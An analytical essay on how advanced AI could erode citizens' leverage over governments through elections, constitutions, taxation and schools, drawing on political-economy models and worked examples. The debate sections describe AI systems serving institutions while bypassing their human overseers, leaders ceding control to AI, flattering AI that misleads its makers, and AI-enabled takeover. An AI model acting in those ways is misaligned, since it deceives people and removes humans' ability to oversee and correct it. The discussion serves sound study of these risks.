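# How advanced AI could affect elections, constitutions, taxation and public education

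## How elections, constitutions, taxes and schools tie governments and citizens together

Citizens and governments influence each other through elections, constitutional law, taxation and public schooling. Voters choose and dismiss office-holders, and courts hold officials to a constitution. Taxes fund the state and give its officials a stake in citizens' earnings. Schools teach children skills and what their country expects of them. All four institutions developed when people did nearly all the work, in offices and classrooms as well as factories. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people are now paid to do, would change that. People disagree about how much of the present relationship between governments and citizens would survive.

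### Explicit and implicit alignment

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well an AI system does what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to governments and economies, defining it as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. A government is therefore aligned to the extent that it does what its citizens want, whether or not this is just. A government that expels a minority because most citizens want it to is closely aligned with the majority, but has done the minority a terrible wrong. The phrase "individually or collectively" is also difficult to apply because citizens want different things. Anyone who says that a government's alignment has fallen needs to explain whose wishes it now neglects.

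Explicit alignment is citizens' deliberate control of government through formal channels such as votes, lawsuits and petitions, as when a town's voters remove a mayor who let the buses stop running. Implicit alignment is the responsiveness that arises because the state needs its citizens' labour, taxes, military service and cooperation. Citizens need not intend to influence the government, or even know that they do. The same town might keep its buses running even with no election approaching, because people who cannot get to work earn no wages to tax.

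In practice, deliberate influence and dependence overlap. Kulveit and colleagues count strikes among the deliberate ways people steer an economy, yet a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Likewise, a soldier's right to refuse an unlawful order matters most when the government has nobody else to send. Formal channels may therefore draw part of their force from dependence on people, and if AI removed that dependence, the channels could remain in law but lose some of their effect.

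How large a part implicit pressure plays is an open question. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it may matter even more than elections do, and that its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This reasonably explains why evidence is scarce, but it isn't evidence that they are right. Their thesis of gradual disempowerment builds on this suspicion. It holds that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without anyone seizing power.

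### Influence in both directions

Elections, courts and the need for tax revenue give governments reasons to serve their citizens. A party that ignores voters may lose office, a judge can rule against an official who breaks the law, and a government that lets its workforce fall sick will collect less tax. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive largely because they relied on their people for resources such as taxes. Autocrats are under less pressure because they don't face honest elections, but they still need humans to staff the police and have to worry about coups and uprisings.

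Schooling, law, public information and benefits work in the other direction, attaching citizens to their governments. Schools teach children the national language and how voting works, and a pension gives an elderly man a reason to want the state to last. Much of this is beneficial, because no government could coerce everyone all the time. Even basic functions such as keeping order and collecting taxes depend on widespread voluntary compliance, a point that Kulveit and colleagues take from the political scientist Margaret Levi. Shared rules and a habit of consent make that compliance easier to secure. But governments can also use schools and broadcasts to indoctrinate people.

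This second direction complicates the definition of alignment as a match between what a government does and what its citizens want. A government can change its policies to suit the public, or it can influence the public to want the policies it already has. A school system that taught every child to adore the ruling party would, under this definition, produce a very well aligned government. A high degree of alignment is therefore weak evidence of citizens' power unless we also know whether the government's policies or the citizens' preferences changed to produce it.

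### The four institutions and where AI can enter

In *AI and Democracy*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, George and Klaus (2026) sort the effects of AI on democracy into four domains: elections, citizen deliberation, government services, and social cohesion. Taxation and schooling are not separate domains, although social cohesion includes the effects of AI on jobs. The list works well for explicit alignment, but a study of implicit alignment has to add taxes and schools, because that is where the state most directly needs capable, earning citizens.

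**Elections** let citizens choose who governs them and remove those people without violence. They need voters who turn out, staff who count honestly and losers who accept the count. AI affects elections mainly through what voters know. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered US voters, reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. Far more people encounter AI without looking for it. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) warn that when AI reaches so many people, even a weak political bias in its answers could shift opinion. They also think that AI could give voters more accurate and balanced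 information, and that people could misuse it to overwhelm election offices.

**Constitutions** settle who may decide what, and which rights a government must respect. A constitution has effect only when ministers obey judges, clerks apply the law, and police officers refuse orders that it forbids. Kulveit and colleagues put great weight on these people, since those who carry out a policy can also question it. AI can advise officials, by drafting a bill or telling a minister what the law is, or replace them, by deciding a citizen's claim. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey cited by George and Klaus, 64% of US federal employees and 51% of state and local employees reported using an AI application at least several times a week. The discretion that lets officials refuse a wicked order also lets them take bribes, and Kulveit and colleagues think that automated government might have less petty corruption.

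**Taxes** pay for everything else. To collect them, a state needs people and firms to declare what they earn, and employers to hand over part of each pay packet. AI can affect taxation by taking over work that people are now paid to do. Kulveit and colleagues report that the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. When a firm replaces an accountant with software, the salary disappears along with the income tax and social contributions on it, and the money becomes profit or lower prices. The state might then run short of revenue, or it might raise plenty by taxing AI companies. The second case worries Kulveit and colleagues more, because a government that no longer depends on taxing wages has less reason to care whether citizens are healthy, skilled and content. They compare such a state to a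 rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its people's work.

**Public schools** teach the skills that employers pay for and the rules that citizens live under. They depend on parents to send their children, teachers to follow the curriculum and pupils to make some effort. AI can do some of the teaching, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to offer personal educational support on a scale that human teachers could never reach. It would also allow whoever sets the software's instructions to reach every pupil directly, whereas today lessons pass through thousands of teachers, any of whom may soften or skip them. Kulveit and colleagues also predict that firms and individuals will invest less in human skills as soon as they expect AI to take over the work, well before it does, and governments could spend less on schools for the same reason.

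### AI in late 2026

The best AI systems of late 2026 are very good at long tasks with checkable answers and noticeably weaker at work that calls for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The figures accompanied new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, whose researchers add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). At the research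 group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tried six models on the group's own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). So current systems are not yet advanced AI in the sense used here, though they are improving fast. They are already very widely used. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that the count may include some people more than once because they have several accounts or devices. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that about half of US adults use chatbots, a quarter use them daily, and 38% of those with jobs use them for work.

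### What each kind of evidence can establish

No country has yet replaced most of its workers and officials with AI, so nobody can observe the effects directly. Several kinds of evidence do exist, but they support very different kinds of conclusions.

A theoretical model shows that a conclusion follows from assumptions. Take a toy example. A ruler pays for a child's schooling only if

*tW* + *v* > *c*,

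where *c* is the cost of the schooling, *W* is what it adds to the child's lifetime earnings, *t* is the tax rate on those earnings, and *v* is what the parents' votes are worth to the ruler. The term *tW* stands for implicit alignment and *v* for explicit alignment. Suppose that schooling costs $120,000 and adds $500,000 to earnings, and that the tax rate is 30%. The ruler gains $150,000 in tax and builds the school even if nobody votes. Now let AI compete with the graduate, so that schooling adds only $100,000. The tax gain drops to $30,000, and the child goes to school only if the votes are worth more than $90,000. The algebra is beyond dispute. Whether rulers reason like this, and how large *v* is in a real democracy, are questions for some other method.

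Fiscal calculations with real numbers in a model of this kind can show how much revenue a country would lose if the labour share fell from 60% to, say, 40% under today's tax rates. Such calculations assume that the share falls and that parliament leaves the rates alone, and provide no evidence that either will happen.

Some states have come to depend more on their people and others less, but these cases are only analogies for the effects of AI. Oil money can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers, as the profits of AI companies could. But the ruler of an oil state still needs people to draft laws, teach classes and patrol streets. AI could do some of that work, so the analogy may understate its effects. The analogy may also overstate them, because a long-established democracy that grew rich from AI would already have courts and parties that many oil states never had.

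Experiments are much better at isolating a cause. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to see a message or not, so that a later difference between the groups comes from the message. Summerfield and colleagues collected the early trials of political messages written by large language models, AI systems trained on text. In one trial, messages from the model GPT-3 raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2 to 4%. They also averaged the results across trials, but cautioned against reading much into the average because the models, issues and comparison groups all differed. Such trials usually measure short-run effects on people who have been asked to pay attention. A few follow participants for longer, and one found that conversations with a language model weakened belief in conspiracy theories for two months. Researchers cannot use this method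 to study changes to whole countries, such as the loss of their income-tax base, because they cannot assign those changes at random.

Researchers who observe real elections and government offices avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but they have no control group, and much else changes at the same time. George and Klaus report that by 2024 the level of democracy for the average person in the world had fallen back to where it was in 1985, and that autocracies outnumbered democracies, 91 to 88, for the first time in twenty years. This decline began before chatbots existed. If it continues, the spread of AI over the same years will not be enough to show that AI is the cause.

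Legal analysis can establish what a constitution permits and what remedy a citizen has when software makes a decision, but not whether officials comply. Surveys record what people say they do and want, and the answers depend on the question. Guskin and Schreier (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that the share of US adults who had used chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. But Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In the older version, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and asked whether they had "ever used" one. Use has surely grown, but the 16-point difference doesn't measure the growth precisely.

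Tests of what AI can do need the same care. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time the humans took. The system's "time horizon" is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Most of the tasks are software problems with full instructions and an automatic check of the answer. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every job, since most jobs involve other people and have no such check. Deciding an asylum claim and teaching a seven-year-old to read are both jobs like this.

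The gap between AI's performance on tests and in ordinary work can be very wide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Even those data come from research at AI companies, where the work is very different from that of a tax office or a primary school.

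## Theory: would governments serve citizens whose work they no longer need?

Governments that need their citizens have a selfish reason to treat them tolerably well. Political economists were modelling how strong this incentive is long before the recent arguments about AI, which rely heavily on their models, sometimes without the qualifications.

### The argument from dependence

Kulveit and colleagues start from three things a state gets from its people: tax revenue, staff for its army and police, and the officials and judges who apply its laws. They argue that AI could substitute for people in all three roles, and that each substitution would give the state one less reason to please them.

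Taxes are the simplest case. A state that got its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to keep its people skilled and healthy.

Soldiers and police restrain a government because they can refuse particular orders, and because they might overthrow it, or let somebody else do so, if it badly mistreats the population they come from. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints. They would also weaken the public's last resort, an uprising, because a state that could predict one could break it up before it put pressure on anyone. In ministries and courts, AI would first draft and interpret laws and might eventually decide cases. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the law could then become too complicated for people to follow without AI's help.

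A government might foresee these effects and still replace people with AI. A country that kept people in charge of its defence and economic planning could fall behind a rival that used AI instead, so even well-meaning governments are under pressure to adopt it. Saving money is another reason to do so. Rulers who fear their own staff have a further motive, because AI systems they can control don't build up a following or object on grounds of conscience.

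Elections could continue throughout, but Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to matter less once politicians rely on AI for advice about the law. This step in the argument is weaker than the others, because ministers already rely on civil servants in the same way and elections still change what governments do. AI advice would make elections meaningless only if politicians could no longer check it or choose between real alternatives.

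Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, would give the state economic leverage over people who lived on its payments. This would reverse the old relationship, in which the state lived on its citizens' earnings. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the small pieces of text that language models process), raises the same concern and argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to do so. The paper overstates the parallel with oil states when it describes most Saudis and Omanis as abjectly poor. Some oil-rich rulers have spent lavishly on their people to discourage dissent.

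Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine have named a closely related prediction the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that seems to afflict many countries rich in oil or minerals. They think AI resembles oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because it takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states control it, and its owners can grow rich without employing many people. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can threaten those organisations' hold on power, by voting or by revolting. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the oil curse, partly because oil runs out.

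Drago and Laine doubt that rulers who share the wealth because they fear revolt would keep doing so. A ruler could later reverse concessions made under threat, and AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove the threat altogether. They put more faith in democratic institutions that are already strong when the money arrives, as Norway's were when it found oil. They write that parents would still want human teachers, but the state would have no incentive to pay for them. This argument leaves out parents' votes, the *v* in the earlier schooling example.

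### Why rulers make concessions

The idea that rulers grant rights to people they need is old. Tilly, in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, describes a sequence that begins with war. Rulers demand men and money to expand their armies, and people resist. The struggle leads to bargaining, and citizenship emerges from many such bargains. In 1792 revolutionary France stopped reserving the vote for men of some means, largely on the ground that men who might have to fight for a government should help choose it. A few months later it demanded more troops, and an armed crowd in a village near Toulouse called for the death of the regime's supporters. Nobody had planned for citizenship to emerge this way, and Tilly stresses elsewhere that rulers who squeezed their populations to pay for wars didn't set out to create national states either.

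An army of drones would interrupt this sequence at an early step, because the government would no longer need the cooperation of conscripts who could evade service. But even if the theory explains how people won their rights, it may not explain how they keep them.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why a rich elite would give the vote to poor people who would then use it to tax the rich. They argue that the elite feared revolution and had no other believable way to buy off the poor. In their model, a poor majority can seize the economy's capital, though a revolt destroys part of it. Revolt is worthwhile only in certain periods, perhaps because the poor are better organised in some years than in others, and each period has a probability *q* of being one of them. In such a period, the elite can hand over money and keep its power, or it can extend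 the franchise.

The trouble with money is that everyone expects the payments to stop when the danger passes. Let *G* be what a poor person gains from one year of the most generous redistribution possible, and let *β*, a number slightly below 1, be the weight that people give to next year compared with this one. In a democracy the poor vote themselves *G* every year. A promise from the elite, which will pay only in dangerous years, is worth less than democracy by

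*β*(1 − *q*)*G* / (1 − *β*).

Suppose that *G* is $1,000 and *β* is 0.95. If one year in ten is dangerous, the promise is worth $17,100 less than democracy, and the poor may prefer to revolt. If nine years in ten are dangerous, the difference is only $1,900, and the promise may satisfy them. A constant threat of revolt makes democracy less likely because it makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

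In a more recent treatment, *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), the elite gives away just enough to prevent a revolt. No revolt happens, but the possibility of one always influences policy. This makes the theory hard to test, because we would see the same lack of revolutions in rich democracies whether or not fear of revolt kept their governments generous.

AI could have two opposing effects in the Acemoglu–Robinson model. If automated policing made revolt hopeless in every period, the model's elite would give the poor no money and no political concessions. But revolt is more attractive in the model when wealth is more unequal, and AI could make the owners of capital much richer than everyone else. The poor in the model threaten the elite through revolt rather than strikes, so they remain a threat even if nobody wants to hire them. How AI changes the chances of a successful revolt therefore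 matters more in this model than whether people have jobs.

We can't use the model to predict whether existing democracies would survive, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away again. They know that coups happen, but argue in a footnote that once people have the vote and have formed parties, the losses from excluding them are relatively large. Anyone who uses the model to predict the end of democracy in Sweden needs a separate argument about how large those losses are and whether AI would reduce them.

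Acemoglu and Robinson also discuss three other explanations for the wider franchise. The elite's values may have changed, rival factions within it may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have pushed for the change. They think all three contributed, especially to votes for women, but that fear of revolution was the main reason poorer men got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The more that changed values explain the wider franchise, the smaller the risk to democracy if governments stop needing their citizens' work.

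Selectorate theory focuses on how a leader keeps enough supporters to stay in office, rather than on a contest between rich and poor. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call the people who could support the leader the selectorate, and the supporters the leader needs the winning coalition. A directly elected president needs about half of the voters, while a military ruler may need only a few officers. A budget of $1 billion would give a thousand officers $1 million each, but twenty million voters only $50 each. Leaders with large coalitions therefore do better to spend the money on things that benefit everyone, such as clean air or national defence.

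A leader who fears revolt can respond by improving life for the public or by making it harder for people to organise. Leaders make organising harder by restricting what Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call coordination goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. These restrictions also hurt the economy, because people need many of the same freedoms to trade and work together. A leader who relies on taxing ordinary work therefore loses revenue through repression, while a leader with "free resources", meaning income such as oil money or foreign aid that takes little labour to produce, loses almost none.

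Profits from highly automated companies would fit this definition well. For autocracies, I know of no clearer theoretical reason to fear them.

 

The theory gives less cause for alarm in established democracies, where a leader needs millions of votes wherever the revenue comes from. Gallagher and Hanson add that who belongs to the coalition matters at least as much as its size, and note that narrow coalitions in East Asia presided over rapid development. A small ruling group of AI investors would probably want different policies from one of the same size that included trade union leaders.

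### An illustration: when does a ruler concede?

Citizens can get protection from being needed and from institutions, and a simple example with invented numbers separates the two. A ruler has revenue of 100, and a share *s* of it depends on citizens' work. The citizens demand concessions that would cost the ruler 12. If the ruler refuses, there is a 30% chance of losing all the revenue that depends on their work, an expected loss of 30*s*. The ruler concedes when 30*s* is greater than 12, that is, when *s* is above 0.4.

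Suppose that citizens already have these rights, and that the ruler would lose a further 5 by abolishing them, because judges would resist and opposition parties would organise. The ruler keeps the rights in place as long as 30*s* + 5 is greater than 12, which means as long as *s* is above about 0.23.

| Share of revenue that depends on citizens' work | Expected loss from refusing | Would the ruler grant new rights? | Would the ruler keep existing rights? |
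|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | 9 | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | 6 | No | No |

At a share of 0.3, citizens keep rights they could no longer win. A country could drift into this position without any visible change in its politics. If abolishing these rights cost more than 12, they would survive even at a share of zero.

The result is very sensitive to the 30% chance of successful resistance. If AI policing cut it to 10%, the ruler would never grant new rights, and existing ones would survive only while *s* stayed above 0.7. Automating the police could therefore do more damage to rights than automating the workforce.

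The example also holds total revenue at 100, which hides a weakness in the comparison with oil states. Suppose AI raised revenue to 1,000 while citizens' work still brought in 40. Their share would drop from 40% to 4%, but the ruler would still risk losing 40 by provoking them. A falling share is dangerous only if citizens also contribute less in absolute terms, resistance becomes less likely to succeed, or concessions become more expensive. A ruler with 1,000 could also spare 12 much more easily, and so would need less goodwill to do it.

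### The case of pensioners

Retired people are already in much the position these theories describe for everyone. Most do no paid work, yet democratic governments pay them large sums, and politicians are afraid to stop because pensioners are numerous and their votes count as much as anyone else's. This is a serious objection to the view that elections work only because the state needs people's labour.

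Pensioners can do well without being needed partly because they live among workers. A government that cut pensions would also anger workers, who expect pensions of their own and whose taxes it needs. Many voters would have to support their parents if the state did not, and the soldiers and officials who would have to enforce an unpopular cut have parents too. If almost everyone lived on transfers and AI did most of the state's work, much of this protection would be gone, so the example of pensioners doesn't show that a whole population could do well without being needed.

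### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Even if ordinary citizens lose their influence over the state, some people might still control it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that states would have less reason to serve people whose labour had no value. He expects power to concentrate among capital owners, business executives and government officials, but he doubts that these people would lose power too, unless the AI were misaligned.

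Davidson argues that people who earn no wages can still own capital, and if AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems could push their pay down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax anything above that. He also argues that so few countries and companies lead in AI that their leaders could reach a deal, after asking truthful AI advisers where the race was heading. His rough guess, after a couple of days' thought, is that a world in which everybody loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

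Kulveit answered in the comments that formal power can become ceremonial. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though the monarchy has lost almost all its say over them. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge, so the humans at the top would approve whatever the systems proposed. If the systems instead obeyed one person, such as a president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, which he thinks both officials and citizens would fight.

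Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI was guillotined. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers without resisting because they had seen what happened to earlier kings. On this reading, the history of monarchy resembles a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others. The objection seriously weakens the analogy as a picture of gradual change, but it doesn't affect the narrower point that a title can long outlive the power that went with it.

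Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice that their AI systems were bypassing them to serve the institution, and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's analogy doesn't answer these questions. Krueger, who co-wrote the original paper, suggested instead that leaders may knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI takes over afterwards. Each leader who accepts makes it harder for the others to refuse, because they have to keep up in the meantime. Leaders may also fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. Davidson thinks this still involves misaligned AI, since a leader could otherwise hand over to a system that represented human interests.

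Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies whose customers prefer flattery to bad news. None sells an AI that is truthful about the long-term danger, and eventually the companies' own executives believe what their products tell them. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

This dispute matters less to most citizens than its length suggests, because even Davidson's version, in which a small elite keeps control, is bad for everyone outside the elite. The exchange about property concerns them more directly. Davidson proposed that the state could give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so that they would not depend on a new decision to pay them each year. Kulveit replied that property rights depend on the state to enforce them,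 and Davidson pointed out that they already do. Duvenaud, a third author of the paper, answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. He also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had, at the time, no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Universal ownership would thus protect people better than an annual payment, but it would not replace the protection of being able to earn a wage.

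### Resistance and the balance of power

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the gradual path on different grounds, arguing that it lacks the social mechanisms that would carry a society along it. He finds that Kulveit and colleagues describe plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and that the people in their account are mostly passive. In reality, people form movements, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the skilled professionals whom AI threatens may organise better than weavers did. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's labour protections softening shocks that would hit harder in the United States.

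Davidson is right that a theory of lost power should explain why people don't defend it. But his examples are less reassuring than they look, because he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance also draws on the bargaining power that people may be losing. Workers can strike effectively while employers need them, so the timing of resistance matters as much as its likelihood. Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on this risk until it begins to unfold, when people will understand it better and have stronger AI to help. If citizens' leverage shrinks in the meantime, the harm from waiting could outweigh the benefit of the extra knowledge.

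*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once AI systems allocate resources, human deliberation looks slow and expensive by comparison, so institutions cut it to save money, even if nobody intends any harm. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why voters or courts wouldn't insist on keeping human judgment where they value it.

Acemoglu and Robinson's later work explains this more fully with the "narrow corridor," the space between a state too weak to protect people from each other and a state so strong that it oppresses them. Liberty grows in this corridor while state and society compete on fairly equal terms, a balance Acemoglu described to MIT News as necessary.

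*The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) models this idea as a contest between the elite that controls the state and the citizens outside it. In each period, both sides decide how much to invest in their own strength, and their relative strength affects how they divide the country's output. When they are evenly matched, both keep investing. If one side falls far behind, it gives up because catching up would take too much investment, and the stronger side can then invest less. Three outcomes are stable: a despotic state such as Prussia, a weak one such as old Montenegro, and an inclusive one such as Switzerland, which ends up with the most capable state of the three. Small early differences can determine which outcome a country reaches.

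In this model, a gradual change in technology could produce an abrupt change in politics. Suppose AI made the state a little stronger every year and citizens' groups no stronger at all. For a while, people would organise harder to keep up. Past some point they would stop trying, and a modest reversal of the technology might not get them to start again. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2023), the later version of the theory, treats state capacity as both productive and useful for controlling society. AI fits that description, since a system that pays benefits quickly can also keep track of everyone who claims them.

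AI could also help citizens to organise, read legislation and challenge officials. In the model, if it strengthened them as fast as it strengthened the state, the country could still stay in the corridor. Acemoglu and Robinson also show that the same outside pressure can push one country into the corridor and another out of it, so they think the threat of war has only limited power to explain how states develop. Competition over AI could have equally mixed effects, as Jedlička would expect.

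Nobody can yet measure how close a particular democracy is to losing the balance of power between state and society. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) used four language models to score the power of each in twelve countries, decade by decade. For some countries, the scores for society rose and fell with an established expert index. In most countries, changes in the scores for state power showed almost no relation to the expert measure, partly because that measure covered only control of territory, which hardly changes in stable states.

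The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a much faster route out of the corridor, through artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than any human. It describes liberal democracy as depending on a balance in which no single bad actor can do too much damage. A superintelligence could end that balance even if it did exactly what it was asked, because whoever controlled it could defeat the army, ignore the legislature and rule for as long as they liked. A commenter replied that the atomic bomb also gave a few people enormous power, and that Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built it, didn't take over the country. But even with the bomb, Oppenheimer would have needed soldiers, tax collectors and clerks who were willing to obey him, and advanced AI could replace them.

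## Theory: what rulers would do if changing public opinion became cheap

The rulers in the models above take citizens' wishes as given and decide whether to concede or repress. Rulers could also try to change what citizens want. Governments have long done this through school curricula and public broadcasting, but those tools are slow and give everyone much the same message. A language model can write a different argument for every voter and revise it after each reply. If these arguments persuaded enough voters, a government could obey every formal rule of democracy, act only with majority support, and still do whatever it liked.

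### One ruling elite

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what state of public opinion a ruling elite would choose if it could pay to change it. His model has one issue and two possible policies, and *p* is the share of the public that supports policy 1. The elite can carry out policy 1 if *p* is above one half, policy 0 if *p* is below one half, and either if *p* is exactly one half. It gains *H* in each period that it gets the policy it wants, but what it wants can change, for example if a recession makes an earlier promise inconvenient. Shifting support by a distance *x* costs *c*(*x*), which rises faster than *x* because the first few people are easier to win over than the last few. Opinion then stays the same until someone pays to change it again.

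In this model, a single elite never pushes opinion away from an even split. If it already has a majority, extra supporters add nothing now and would make it harder to win a majority for a different policy if it changed its mind. If it lacks a majority, it needs to reach only 50%, and any money spent going further is wasted. Paying to move opinion towards an even split can be worthwhile as insurance, because when the public is close to 50–50, the elite can cheaply get a majority for whichever policy it wants next.

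Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". He proves that over an unlimited number of periods, the elite's expected payoff is highest when opinion is split evenly, and that opinion stays there once it arrives. In his numerical solutions, the pull is stronger when the elite is more patient or has more at stake. The elite's motives make no difference, so a well-meaning government that wants to change policy when the facts change, and must persuade the public each time, has the same reason to keep people divided as a corrupt one.

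### A worked example

Suppose there are two years, *H* is 1, and the cost of persuasion is *k* times the square of the shift in public opinion. The elite cares equally about both years. This year it wants policy 1, which 70% of people support, and there is an even chance that it will want policy 0 next year.

When *k* is 100, moving support from 70% to 50% costs 100 × 0.2² = 4, which is four times what a policy is worth. The elite leaves opinion alone, and if it changes its mind next year it goes without. When *k* is 10, the same move costs only 0.4, so the elite will certainly make it if it has to, and it may as well do part of the work now. If it moves support to *q* this year, its expected persuasion cost over the two years is

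10(0.7 − *q*)² + ½ × 10(*q* − 0.5)².

The factor of one half is the probability that the elite changes its mind, since it makes next year's move only in that case. The total is lowest when *q* is 0.633. The elite therefore spends 0.044 on persuading some of its own supporters to switch sides, which lowers its support from 70% to about 63% and its total expected cost from 0.20 to 0.13.

| What the elite does this year | Expected payoff, *k* = 100 | Expected payoff, *k* = 10 |
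|---|---|---|
| Leaves support at 70% | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Moves support to 63.3% | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| Moves support to 50% | −2.00 | 1.60 |

The size of the shift depends on how likely the elite is to change its mind. If the chance were one in ten rather than one in two, support would shift by less than two points.

Kunievsky concludes that cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift towards an even split, but the example fits this conclusion only loosely. Support stays at 70% until *k* falls below 37.5, then drops to 63.3%. Further reductions in *k* have no effect because they lower the cost of persuasion by the same proportion this year and next. Kunievsky's formal proof avoids this by making persuasion cheaper today while holding the value of the future fixed. His numerical solutions, which let costs fall in every period, fit his conclusion better. As costs fall, the elite intervenes from a much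 wider range of starting points and moves opinion more quickly.

### When a rival governs next year

Now suppose a rival elite takes over next year and always wants the opposite policy. Opinion near 50% becomes a liability for today's elite, because the rival can move it just as cheaply. With *k* at 10, if 70% support a policy the rival dislikes, the rival would spend 0.4 to lower support to 50% and would gain 1. Today's elite can therefore expect no benefit next year if it leaves opinion alone.

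Today's elite does better by raising support for policy 1 to about 82%, at a cost of 0.135. Reversing the policy would then cost the rival 1, which equals its gain, and in the model the rival doesn't try. Policy 1 stays in place, and there is a 50% chance that today's elite will still want it. The elite's expected payoff rises from 1 to about 1.37.

Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks", and they make the effect of cheaper persuasion hard to predict. With *k* at 100, a 70% majority is already safe from the rival, so the elite does nothing. Lowering *k* to 10 therefore makes the public more united. But if *k* falls below 4, the rival can profitably overturn even unanimous support, so no position is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations over a long horizon, opinion converges on an even split when *k* is this low. The outcome also depends on who starts with the majority. If today's elite wanted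 the policy that only 30% support, then with *k* at 10 it would move opinion to 50%, get its way for a year and let the rival win the next one.

A more united public isn't necessarily good. Policy and opinion match more closely only because the rulers changed opinion, as they do when schools teach children to adore the ruling party. In this case, the rulers did it to stop their successor from governing.

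### What the model leaves out

Rulers in Kunievsky's model can't lose office by being unpopular. When there is a single elite, it rules forever, and when there are two rivals, they take turns on a fixed schedule. The public can block a policy but can't dismiss a government, so the model is of little use for studying elections as a way of punishing bad rulers.

Kunievsky's model also treats division as harmless to the elite, although he acknowledges that polarization can bring political violence and make it harder for a society to solve problems together. These effects could easily matter, because moving support from 70% to 63% improves the elite's expected payoff by only 0.067, or about 7% of what one year of its preferred policy is worth. A little extra unrest could outweigh that gain. Implicit alignment may therefore restrain this kind of manipulation too, since unrest hurts a government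 more when it depends on its citizens' work.

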